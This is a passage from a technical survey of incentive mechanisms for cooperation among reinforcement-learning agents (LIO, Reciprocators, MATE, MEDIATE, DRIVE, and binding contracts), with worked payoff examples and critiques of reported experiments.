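1. The agents play an episode. At each step, agent j receives its extrinsic reward plus the payments from all the other agents.
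2. Each agent updates its policy parameters from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ, using an ordinary policy-gradient step to increase this combined reward.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent i adjusts the parameters ηᵢ of its incentive function to increase its own extrinsic return in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first one.

Leaving the cost aside, the gradient for the fourth step is

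∇Jᵢ = Σ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ(∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ)

where Jᵢ is the giver's extrinsic return in the new episode and the sum runs over the other agents j. The first factor measures how different payments would have changed the recipient's update. The second measures how the recipient's new policy affects the giver's return.

In a one-step Escape Room, suppose the giver always goes to the door, and its partner pulls the lever with probability q = e^θ/(1 + e^θ) and otherwise stays put. The giver's average reward is 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1. When q is 1/2, raising the payment for pulling by 1 adds q(1 − q) = 1/4 to the partner's gradient, and so adds β/4 to its updated θ, where β is its step size. The giver's average reward rises at a rate of 11 × 1/4 = 2.75 per unit of θ. Raising the payment by 1 therefore adds about 2.75 × β/4 ≈ 0.69β to that reward, so the giver raises its payment.

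This result holds whatever the current payment is. Even if the giver pays only 0.5, which is too little to make pulling the lever worthwhile, a slightly larger payment slows the partner's shift away from pulling, and the gradient reflects that difference. A learner that relies on trial and error doesn't get this guidance.

The calculation resembles a planning agent's look-ahead, except that each giver pursues its own return instead of social welfare. The giver also waits for the recipient to learn before judging the payment. When Yang and colleagues skipped the second episode and reused the first with a statistical correction, the giver earned less, had more variable results and paid more than it needed to.

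### Who bears the cost

The cost in the fourth step is the discounted sum of the payments the agent makes, multiplied by a coefficient α. This cost affects only the incentive function. The policy learns from extrinsic reward and payments received, with no deduction for payments made. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not bear the cost because it doesn't choose the payments.

LIO payments are therefore not budget-balanced, and α determines how strongly an agent avoids making them. If α is too large, payments fall to zero before agents have learned what effect the payments have. If it is zero, agents may make payments that serve no purpose. Yang and colleagues found that values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. In Escape Room, they set α to 1 but trained the cost part with a separate learning rate, one tenth of the rate used for the rest of the incentive function.

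A rough calculation shows why the cost needs so little weight. Suppose the recipient directly adjusts its probability of cooperating, with a step size of 0.001, and its cooperation is worth 2 to the giver. Paying 1 more for cooperation raises that probability by 0.001 in the next episode, which is worth 0.002 to the giver. If the recipient already cooperates half the time, the higher payment costs 0.5 on average. An agent that weighted this cost and benefit equally would cut its payments, even though the recipient keeps what it has learned and later payments add to it. LIO counts only the next episode's benefit. Yang and colleagues list a longer look-ahead and an adaptive cost as open problems.

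### Results when every agent can pay

Yang and colleagues first tested LIO in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, so greed and fear are both 1, as in the earlier version of the game. If an agent receives a payment c for cooperating and d for defecting, its probability of cooperating changes in proportion to c − d − 1. Its partner gains 2 from that cooperation whether the partner cooperates or defects, so the partner's update always raises c and lowers d. Cooperation becomes the dominant action once c − d exceeds 1.

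Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation if they follow exact gradients. With gradients estimated from play, pairs came close to the best total of −2 in 20 runs. But the proof leaves out the cost of paying, and the experiment set α to zero. These results show that agents can find payments that work, but not that they would still make them if they had to bear the cost.

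In Escape Room, where payments did carry a cost, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 with two agents and 8 with three agents when two must pull the lever. Each result again comes from 20 runs. Ordinary policy-gradient learners ended with negative totals. Adding a giving action, with either fixed or adjustable amounts, let them solve the game in some runs but not others. LOLA agents with giving actions were also inconsistent. LIO also reached the best possible total in a five-agent game where three agents must pull the lever.

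The Cleanup test used two agents on small maps, with five runs per method. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it. Their combined return approached that of a centralised learner trained on the joint reward. Ordinary actor-critic agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples. They did worse than LIO whether or not they had actions for giving each other rewards. Agents with Hughes and colleagues' guilt penalty also did worse than LIO.

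The LIO agents had separate networks, so this is better evidence about independent learners than MetaGrad's Cleanup result, in which the agents shared policy parameters. However, the incentive function received a direct signal of which agents had fired their cleaning beams, which helped it identify the behaviour worth rewarding.

The apple collector still had to learn whether a beam had hit any waste. Yang and colleagues tested this by pairing it with scripted agents at several points in training. Up to episode 35,000, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for a miss. After episode 40,000, it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it had no more misses to learn from. Agents therefore need to keep exploring, or the incentive function may lose distinctions it has already learned.

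### Paying for cooperation while defecting

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated only when both could pay. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Their combined extrinsic reward was close to −3 per round, halfway between −4 for mutual defection and −2 for mutual cooperation.

The LIO agent had no reason to cooperate in return. It gains 1 by defecting whatever its partner does, and its partner couldn't pay it to stop. Even if the LIO agent had to fund its own payments, it could profit by offering slightly more than 1. It would then earn about −1 per round, while its partner would earn about −2, nearly the same as from mutual defection. The LIO agent would keep nearly all the gain because its objective gives no weight to its partner's welfare.

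A recipient can end up worse off than if it had never responded to payments. In an asymmetric Escape Room, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. With an ordinary learner as its partner, a LIO agent at the door quickly brought the total reward close to 9. LOLA with a giving action did so in only two of 20 runs. But the LIO agent's partner averaged less than zero, even with payments included, when it could have earned zero by staying put.

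Yang and colleagues explain that payments don't have to stay above 1 throughout training. Once the partner strongly favours the lever and explores less, it may keep pulling it even when the payment is smaller than the reward it loses by doing so. Social welfare can therefore be high while the agent pulling the lever makes a net loss.

### What a giver has to know

Standard LIO assumes that each agent has access to the other agents' policy parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which each agent fits a model of another agent's policy to its observed actions, then simulates that agent's learning step and differentiates through the simulation. Baumann and colleagues had proposed fitting such a model for their planner. The decentralised version solved the two-agent and three-agent Escape Rooms, but learned more slowly than standard LIO.

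Even in the decentralised version, the giver must observe or estimate the other agent's observations, actions and extrinsic rewards, and must know that the other agent learns by reinforcement learning. This is fairly easy in Escape Room because every agent sees everyone's position. In an environment where agents see only their surroundings, the giver would have to reconstruct each recipient's view before it could estimate that recipient's policy.

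Kong and colleagues address this problem by training a network to convert an agent's own observation into an estimate of what another agent sees. The agent uses the estimate to predict the other's actions, and it needs these predictions to set its gifts. It must see every agent's actions but doesn't need to know how the other agent learns. In a four-agent Cleanup game, one agent using this method played with three ordinary learners. It paid one of them to clean, and the other two benefited as well. An agent using the method also gave less to a scripted agent that never cleaned than to one that always did.

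Kong and colleagues found that LIO performed poorly in all four of their larger games, including Coin and a version of Cleanup without a cleaning beam, though they ran only five seeds per method. They point out that someone must set the scale of LIO's payments by hand. Altmann and colleagues replace learned payments with a fixed protocol that handles changing rewards.

Researchers have relaxed the same requirements for central designers. *IQ-Flow* (2023) learns incentives from stored experience without seeing or modelling the agents' parameters. The planner in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) sets incentives using only the behaviour it observed in earlier rounds.

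### Who pays when several agents benefit

With more than two agents, each may prefer to let another pay. Suppose three agents play Escape Room and only one has to pull the lever. If one of the others pays the lever-puller 2, the payer ends up with 8, while the third agent also leaves through the door and keeps 10. Researchers call this a second-order social dilemma because agents are tempted to free-ride on the incentives meant to solve the original one.

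Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied this in a one-step game with ten agents. Contributing to a shared pot costs 1 and adds 3 to it. Agents that contribute can also fine defectors, paying 0.35 for each one. Those that contribute without punishing get the same benefits but save 0.35 per defector, so agents learn to stop punishing and only contribute. Defectors then take over because nobody is left to punish them. No starting mix of behaviours led to stable cooperation.

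Dong and colleagues' remedy is to push agents that behave similarly to give similar incentives. In the one-step game, contributors who punish and those who don't tend to switch to whichever group is larger, which makes cooperation stable from some starting points. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent's learning objective included a penalty for giving different incentives from agents with similar behaviour. The agents learned the value of each incentive by Q-learning, so they didn't have to differentiate through other agents' learning updates.

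In tests with five random seeds, LIO learned to cooperate in a three-agent Cleanup game but did worse as the number of agents grew. Dong and colleagues' method achieved stable cooperation in the larger games, largely because of the similarity penalty. Without the penalty, it did worse than every alternative they tested in Cleanup with five and ten agents, including LIO. Each payment also reduced the giver's own reward by only a tenth of what the recipient gained or lost.

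The penalty is a form of central reward shaping, because the designer rather than the agents decides that similar agents should make similar payments. Each agent must also see what incentives the others give. Agents still make individual payments, but they no longer choose them purely out of self-interest.

### Influencing others without payments

An agent can also reward or punish another through its ordinary actions. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators that do this without a payment channel or any knowledge of how other agents learn.

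A Reciprocator estimates how much each action by its partner raises or lowers its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. It adds these effects to a running balance and subtracts the effects of its own actions on the partner. At each step, it receives an extra training reward equal to the balance multiplied by its current effect on the partner. For example, it receives an extra 3 for raising the partner's expected return by 1.5 when the balance is 2, or for lowering it by 1.5 when the balance is −2.

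Zhou and colleagues compared Reciprocators with other methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent earns −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The table shows average rewards when one agent is an ordinary learner. The MFOS method learns how to influence opponents by playing through their training many times.

| Partner | Ordinary learner's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
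| Another ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| MFOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 |

MFOS gained 1.33 compared with a pair of ordinary learners, while its partner gained 0.10. With a Reciprocator, both agents came close to the reward for mutual cooperation. In the Coin game, two Reciprocators learned to collect mostly their own coins.

Reciprocators still need to observe the full state and every agent's actions and rewards. The designer must also choose the weight of the extra reward, which makes this another case of reward shaping. Cooperation can be unstable. Once an ordinary partner becomes predictable, its actions no longer differ from what the Reciprocator expects, so the extra reward fades. The Reciprocator then exploits its partner until the balance changes and cooperation returns.

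### Misusing the incentive channel

Yang and colleagues warn that agents might use learned incentives to exploit one another. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulated robot versions of Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten runs per environment. One agent sent payments as usual but left the payments it received out of its policy updates.

In Escape Room, the agent that ignored payments consistently earned more than the others, and the group reached the highest total reward sooner. With two agents, this took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, and with four, it took 10,500 instead of 14,000. The agents probably needed less time to settle who would pull the lever because one of them could not be persuaded to do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ignoring payments gave the agent its maximum reward but prevented the pair from reaching the highest total.

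In another test, the manipulator sent every other agent a payment of 50 regardless of what that agent did. After about 1,800 episodes of exploration, the Escape Room agents stopped completing the task. Nikkhoo and colleagues argue that the payment is so much larger than all other rewards that it leaves the policy gradient at zero. This explanation is incomplete, because a constant payment doesn't remove the differences between the other rewards.

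Episode length may explain more. Under the original rules, if the payment arrives at every step, an agent collects 250 over five steps by keeping the door shut but only 50 if another agent leaves at the first step, so recipients would have a strong reason to avoid ending the episode. Large payments also make sampled gradients noisier, which could hide the much smaller reward for leaving.

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a similar tactic benefits the giver. In Harvest, an agent with unlimited rewards to give could pay others not to explore, then keep most of the apples for itself. The recipients would not be worse off as long as the payments were worth more than the apples they lost. But if they learned to stay away from the apples and the giver then paid less, they could lose out, much as the lever-puller in the asymmetric Escape Room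 kept working at a loss.

Chelărescu suggests that agents should be able to reject incentives based on the giver's reputation. LIO recipients cannot do this, because every payment enters the reward they learn from. Ignoring all payments would protect an agent from bribes. Nikkhoo and colleagues' manipulator benefited from doing so, but only because other agents still responded to payments. If both agents in a two-agent Escape Room ignored payments, neither would have a reason to pull the lever. Recipients would need to distinguish useful offers from harmful ones, a problem that neither Yang and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues solve.

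## Can agents cooperate by following a fixed rule for exchanging reward?

In LIO, each agent has to learn what reward to give others, and recipients can't object to what they receive. With an exchange rule, a designer specifies when agents send reward to one another, how much they send and how recipients respond. The agents follow this rule at every step and learn only their ordinary actions.

### Requests and responses in MATE

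Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced a rule called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE). Each agent tests whether things are going at least as well as it expected. Agent i computes

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

where rᵢ is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor and Vᵢ is its own estimate of the return still to come. The agent passes the test if δᵢ is zero or more. Without discounting, an agent that expected a return of 10, receives 3 and now expects 6 more is 1 worse off than it thought, so it fails.

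The agents then exchange tokens of a fixed value x in two phases:

1. In the request phase, each agent applies the test to its extrinsic reward. If it passes, it sends a token to all its neighbours, the agents it can currently communicate with. Phan and colleagues compare this to thanking them.
2. In the response phase, each recipient repeats the test with the token added to its reward. It replies with +x if it passes and −x if it fails.

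Each agent learns from the sum of its extrinsic reward and the highest request and lowest response it received. Either of the last two terms is zero if no such message arrived. The sum always lies between rᵢ − x and rᵢ + 2x. Because only the lowest response counts, one dissatisfied neighbour, such as one being exploited, can penalise an agent even if all the others are content.

MATE requires much less information than LIO. An agent uses only its own rewards, its own value estimates and the messages it receives, so it doesn't need to see what other agents did or know how they learn.

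### How large the token must be

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators pass the test, send tokens and accept them, so each gains 2x. If only one agent defects, the defector passes the test and sends a token. The cooperator keeps the token but is worse off than it expected, so it replies with −x. Two defectors fail the test and send nothing. Altmann and colleagues summarise these outcomes in a modified payoff matrix, shown here with the payoffs used earlier and a token of 1.5.

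| Own action | Partner's action | Original payoff | With MATE | With a token of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R = 3 | R + 2x | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 0 | S + x | 1.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | T = 4 | T − x | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 1 | P | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, which means x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, the condition is S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. Both hold if

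x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

In this game, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is 1/3, so the token must be at least 1. At exactly 1, an agent facing a defector gets the same reward whether it cooperates or defects. Any larger token makes cooperation dominant.

The matrix simplifies the test, because an agent's expectations change as it learns. Two agents used to earning 1 from mutual defection would pass the test when they earned 1 again. They would then exchange tokens and receive 1 + 2x each, which would make mutual defection stable. The value estimates also include tokens, so two cooperators that had come to expect 3 + 2x would fail the request test with an extrinsic reward of 3 and stop sending tokens until their expectations fell. The threshold therefore helps in choosing the token's value but doesn't guarantee that learners will cooperate.

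A token can also be too large. If a cooperator expected a reward of 3 and got 0, a token of 3 would make up for the loss, so the cooperator would accept the token and reward the defector. Phan and colleagues warn that agents with very large tokens may learn to bribe the others.

### Reward that no agent pays for

Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's own reward, so when both agents cooperate, the total reward they learn from rises from 2R to 2R + 4x. With a token of 1.5, the total doubles from 6 to 12, while social welfare stays at 6. If one agent defects, the cooperator gains x and the defector loses x, so the total doesn't change.

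Cooperation could be dominant without this extra reward. Suppose that the tokens agents sent came out of their own reward, and that a rejected sender had to give another x to the agent that rejected it. Two cooperators would then end up with R each, a lone cooperator with S + 2x and a lone defector with T − 2x. Cooperation would be dominant if 2x were greater than both P − S and T − R. However, a sender would get back from an accepting partner only what it had sent, so it would gain nothing by making a request, whereas in MATE an accepted request earns the sender x.

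### MATE in experiments

Phan and colleagues set the token to 1 and trained the agents 20 times in each environment. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE did as well as LIO and LOLA. In Coin with two and four agents, it reached the highest social welfare, with LIO second. Phan and colleagues think that in two-agent Coin, one LIO agent collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for going elsewhere.

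In Harvest with six agents, MATE was no more efficient than ordinary independent learning. With twelve agents, LIO and gifting made early gains that later faded, but welfare stayed high under MATE.

The results depended on the test the agents used. In a simpler version, agents compared their current reward with their past average instead of using value estimates. These agents learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and had the lowest welfare of all the trained groups in twelve-agent Harvest.

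Phan and colleagues also made messages fail at random. In four-agent Coin, cooperation declined once 10% of attempts to send or receive a message failed. In Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with those they can see, failure rates of up to 40% had little effect.

### Agreeing on a token

Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, tested eleven token values from 0 to 8 in Coin, with five runs for each. A token of 1 worked well in the standard game, but the range of good values narrowed as the number of agents rose from two to six. When the researchers divided all rewards by ten, a token of 1 no longer worked well.

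The threshold explains part of this pattern. If agents collect a coin at every step in two-agent Coin, the average payoffs are R = 0.5, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0, so the token must be at least 0.5. Pairs with tokens of 0.25, which is below this threshold, cooperated least in a comparison of five token sizes. But dividing the rewards by ten lowers the threshold to 0.05, so a token of 1 must have failed with those smaller rewards because it was too large.

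Pairs also cooperated more when both agents used the same token value, either 1 or 2, than when one used 1 and the other used 2. An agent with a larger token has more influence over its partner than its partner has over it.

MEDIATE extends MATE so that the agents set a common token themselves. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and changes it after each training epoch by

0.1 × (change in V̄ / previous V̄) × |lowest reward so far|

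where V̄ is the median, over the epoch's ten episodes, of the agent's average value estimate. If the lowest reward is −2 and V̄ rises by 10%, the token grows by 0.02. A token can't fall below zero. Multiplying by the lowest reward ties the size of each change to the scale of the game's rewards.

The agents then average their tokens without revealing them. Each agent splits its token into random numbers that add up to the token's value, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Suppose three agents have tokens of 1, 2 and 3. The first might split its token into 4, −2 and −1, keep the 4 and send out the other two. Neither recipient can infer the token from the number it receives. Each agent then adds up the numbers it holds and announces the result. The three results sum to 6, so every agent learns that the average is 2.

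In the isolated version of MEDIATE, each agent bases its next change on its own previous token, while in the synchronised version it bases the change on the agreed average. The table shows final results over eight runs. In Coin, the score is the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour, and in Harvest it is social welfare.

| Method | Two-agent Coin, rewards divided by ten | Six-agent Coin | Harvest |
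|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Adaptive tokens, no agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| Own reward only | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

The benefit of agreement is clearest with six agents, where adaptive tokens without it barely improved on learning from extrinsic reward alone. MEDIATE's advantage over MATE is less certain because both versions of MEDIATE had an uncertainty of ±0.16. In Harvest, MEDIATE's scores were within the margin of error of the scores for agents without incentives.

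The game with smaller rewards is a weaker test of MEDIATE's ability to adapt than it looks. A token of 1 suits the standard game, so the equivalent when rewards are divided by ten is 0.1, and MEDIATE's token starts at that value. It might have done well with little adjustment.

Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, also propose replacing MATE's hand-tuned token with one that adapts.

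### Exchanging differences in DRIVE

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann and colleagues do away with tokens. Under their rule, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), agents exchange differences between their rewards:

1. Each agent applies the same test as in MATE to its extrinsic reward. If it passes, it sends that reward, rᵢ, to its neighbours as a request.
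2. Each neighbour j subtracts rᵢ from its own average reward so far in the epoch, r̄ⱼ, and returns the difference, Δᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ − rᵢ.
3. Each agent then learns from

rᵢ − minⱼ Δⱼᵢ + minⱼ Δᵢⱼ

The first minimum is taken over the differences the agent sent in response to its neighbours' requests, and the second over the differences it received in response to its own requests. Either term is zero if there was no exchange of that kind.

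Suppose agent 1 always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earns 4, while agent 2 always cooperates and earns 0. Agent 1 passes the test and sends 4. Agent 2 fails it and sends no request, but its average is 0, so it returns 0 − 4 = −4. Agent 1's reward becomes 4 − 4 = 0, and agent 2's becomes 0 − (−4) = 4.

DRIVE has swapped T and S. If both agents always cooperate or both always defect, their averages match their current rewards, so the differences are zero and the payoffs remain 3 or 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0; against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1. Greed and fear are both −3, so cooperation dominates in this matrix.

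The swap is exact only if the exploitation is constant. A defector that sends a request and receives none ends up with its partner's average reward, because rᵢ + (r̄ⱼ − rᵢ) = r̄ⱼ. If both agents cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the defector gets 27/10 = 2.7 instead of 3. If the defection comes in the hundredth round, the defector gets 2.97. It also loses reward in later rounds, because its partner's average stays lower for a while. Defecting from established cooperation still leaves the agent worse off, but the immediate loss can be much smaller than the matrix suggests.

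Altmann and colleagues use the partner's average so that one unlucky round doesn't cause a large transfer.

When an agent has several neighbours, DRIVE uses the minimum of their responses, so the worst-off neighbour determines the penalty. If a defector earns 4 and its neighbours average 0 and 1, they return −4 and −3, and the defector loses 4. Adding neighbours that are better off doesn't reduce this penalty. But the two neighbours gain 4 and 3, which is 3 more in total than the defector loses. DRIVE is therefore guaranteed to be budget-balanced only with two agents.

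### When all rewards change together

A fixed token can stop working when the scale of rewards changes, even if the dilemma stays the same. Suppose every reward r becomes cr + b, where c is positive. The order T > R > P > S doesn't change, but MATE's threshold is multiplied by c. Adding b doesn't affect the threshold. If the rewards in the example double, a token of 1.5 falls short of the new threshold of 2.

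In DRIVE, b cancels out of each difference, and c multiplies it:

(cr̄ⱼ + b) − (crᵢ + b) = c(r̄ⱼ − rᵢ)

With c = 2 and b = 10, the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 become 16, 10, 18 and 12. A constantly exploited agent sends back 10 − 18 = −8, which cuts the defector's reward to 10, the new value of S. The agents also normalise their returns in each epoch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which removes c and b from the policy update. Altmann and colleagues point out in a shorter version of the paper that normalisation alone isn't enough for MATE, because the token would still be the wrong size relative to the other rewards.

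The invariance proof does not cover the test that triggers the exchange, in which agents compare the changed reward with value estimates they learned earlier. After a sudden drop in all rewards, every agent might fail the test and stop sending requests, which would restore the original dilemma until the estimates adjusted.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. They used constant rewards and four schedules that varied the rewards by epoch.

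| Schedule | Multiplier for all rewards | Course of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1 + 0.001m | Rises from 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | e^(−0.001m) | Falls from 1 to about 0.02 |
| Steps | 10, plus 1 per 1,000 epochs | Starts at 10 and rises in steps |
| Damped cosine | (1 − m/4,000) × cos²(0.002m) | Oscillates while shrinking to 0 |

With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did best in both versions of Coin and in Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-agent Coin, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. Under the first three schedules, DRIVE's learning curves hardly changed. The cosine schedule caused brief dips when the multiplier neared zero and the dilemma almost disappeared, but cooperation soon recovered.

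With its token kept at 1, MATE maintained cooperation only in Harvest under the linear increase. In all other cases, changing rewards reduced cooperation considerably, sometimes below the level of agents without incentives. LIO remained effective under all four schedules in four-agent Coin but became less effective in the other environments. In both versions of Coin, inequity aversion never did better than learning from extrinsic reward alone.

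These comparisons favour DRIVE partly because of the settings for the other methods. The researchers capped LIO's incentives at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the linear increase, defecting gains an agent more than 3 after epoch 2,000, so even the largest incentive can't make cooperation worthwhile. Under the step schedule, the cap is too low from the start.

The inequity-averse agents had a guilt coefficient of 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had used with running totals of reward. Under the payoff matrix that Altmann and colleagues give for inequity aversion, the coefficient must be at least (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/3 in this Prisoner's Dilemma to remove the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. Multiplying or shifting all rewards doesn't change that ratio, so inequity aversion has the same kind of invariance as DRIVE. Its poor results therefore suggest badly chosen coefficients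 more than sensitivity to scale.

The schedules also provided little evidence about shifts, because only the cosine schedule included one, and it was just 0.001. In Coin, the researchers measured the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour, which doesn't show how many coins the agents collected.

### Agents that break the rule

All the agents in the DRIVE experiments followed the rule honestly, but Altmann and colleagues also analyse what would happen if some did not. In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that sends no request avoids the penalty and keeps its reward of 4, while the cooperator gets 0. DRIVE relies on agents to report their own gains, and a defector's report triggers the penalty against it.

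Withholding requests may not protect a defector forever. As the cooperator keeps earning 0, its value estimate falls until another 0 passes the test. It then sends 0 as a request, and a defector that answers honestly returns 4 − 0 = 4, which transfers its gain to the cooperator. To keep exploiting its partner, the defector would probably have to stop answering requests as well.

If a cooperator withholds its response to a defector, the payoffs also stay at 4 and 0, but the cooperator has no reason to do this because it would lose its compensation.

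False responses are harder to deal with. A neighbour that returns −100 instead of the true difference imposes a loss of 100 on the agent that made the request. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that the rule still works if most responses are truthful. However, an honest majority doesn't prevent this attack, because the rule uses the minimum response, which protects a single exploited agent but also lets a single liar set the penalty.

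If nobody follows the rule, the agents are back in the original game. Altmann and colleagues show that in larger groups, a defector that sends requests still faces a penalty as long as at least one exploited neighbour answers honestly. They admit that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish agents that always defect and never send requests.

Phan and colleagues tested partial compliance with MATE by letting one agent deviate. In four-agent Coin, cooperation fell but stayed above the level of agents without incentives. It fell most when the deviating agent ignored the exchange completely, and less when it avoided the penalties but still received tokens. The payoffs may explain this difference. An agent that counts tokens from satisfied partners but ignores responses earns R + x by cooperating with a cooperator and T by exploiting one, so it still prefers to cooperate with a cooperator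 when x is larger than T − R. An agent outside the exchange compares only R with T.

In twelve-agent Harvest, one deviating agent did not reduce the group's performance. Phan and colleagues report results for the whole group, so the experiment doesn't show whether the deviating agent earned more.

### Why a self-interested agent would follow it

Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent that withholds requests loses the benefits of reciprocal exchange and gains no stable advantage. But in their matrix, two cooperators each get 3 with or without the exchange, so a defector that keeps its 4 loses nothing in that round.

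The argument is stronger if the partner keeps learning. Without the exchange, the partner receives the original game's rewards, so it will eventually learn to defect, and both agents will earn 1. If the agents had to choose openly and permanently at the start whether to follow the rule, each would do better by accepting it and earning 3. An agent could follow the rule until its partner cooperated and then quietly stop, but it would gain 1 per round only until the partner adapted.

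This reasoning is weaker in large groups, because defecting is less risky when the others can cooperate without the defector. If one of twelve agents leaves the exchange, the other eleven can continue to reward and penalise one another, so they may keep cooperating while the twelfth exploits them.

Altmann and colleagues also describe DRIVE as standard reward design, in which a designer adjusts the immediate payoffs so that learners don't have to discover the long-term harm they cause. Under that description, the designer builds the rule into the agents' training, much like inequity aversion, so the agents never choose whether to adopt it. This works if one designer trains all the agents, but if different owners train them, each could gain by switching off the rule for its own agent while the others keep it on.

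## What do binding contracts and reward shares add?

Under an exchange rule such as DRIVE, an agent can stop taking part once its partner cooperates. A contract prevents this because no agent can withdraw after signing. Reward sharing is a simple kind of contract in which each agent promises the others a fixed proportion of its reward.

### Agreeing on a contract before play

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a contracting stage to the start of a Markov game. The same agent always proposes the contract, and the others accept or refuse it. If everyone accepts, the contract stays in force for the whole game; otherwise, the agents play the original game without transfers.

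A contract θ specifies a transfer to or from each agent for every combination of state s and joint action a. The transfers sum to zero, so the contract is budget-balanced. Agent i then learns from

rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)

The contract can also include a single payment on signing. An agent under contract can still take any action, but if it defects, it has to pay the agreed amount.

Suppose that two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5.

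| Own action | Partner's action | Original payoff | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

If both defect, the two transfers cancel. Cooperation now dominates, as it would with any transfer above 1. Both agents also have a reason to sign, because refusing leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 1, while signing leads to a payoff of 3. Once they cooperate, neither agent transfers any reward.

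In earlier work on contracts between learning agents, the agents committed to actions instead of transfers. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that such contracts can't solve Cleanup, because no selfish agent would agree to give up collecting apples to clean the water. If the apple collectors transfer some of their reward to the cleaner in return, the cleaner gains from the agreement too.

### Why every equilibrium becomes optimal

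Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents observe the full state and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare. A set of policies is subgame-perfect if no agent can gain by changing its own policy from any state, including states that normal play never reaches.

This condition rules out empty threats. In Cleanup, an agent could threaten never to clean under any contract, and the others might then see no point in offering one. That can be a Nash equilibrium, but the threat isn't credible because the agent would do better by cleaning if a generous contract were in force.

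For the proof, let W* be the highest possible social welfare and Vⱼ the return that agent j expects if someone refuses the contract.

1. The proposer can get at most W* minus the sum of the other agents' Vⱼ. Any agent that expected less than its Vⱼ would refuse. This step depends on each agent's right to refuse and on the original game as the fallback.
2. The proposer can reach that limit with a "forcing contract". The contract names a policy for each agent that maximises welfare, and it fines any deviation so heavily that obeying is best. Signing payments then bring every other agent to exactly its Vⱼ. This step needs contracts that can identify who deviated, and transfers large enough to deter them.
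3. The other agents now gain nothing by accepting, so they might refuse. The proposer could then leave each of them a tiny amount extra, which they would accept. However little it left them, it could always leave less, so it would have no best proposal. An equilibrium requires one, so in every equilibrium the others accept without the extra amount. This step needs payments that the proposer can make as small as it likes.
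4. A contract that produces less welfare leaves less to divide, so the proposer would fall short of its limit. It therefore always proposes an optimal contract.

Full observation matters most in the second step. In general, the contract has to depend on the state and every agent's action. But if each agent's deviation leads to states that neither the agreed behaviour nor anyone else's deviation could produce, the states before and after a move are enough to identify the deviator, and the contract needs far fewer terms.

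The proof sets the fines at the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times that reward for the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments. This is enough to deter deviation if rewards are never negative. If they can be as negative as they are positive, an agent might gain up to twice that amount by deviating, so the fine would have to double.

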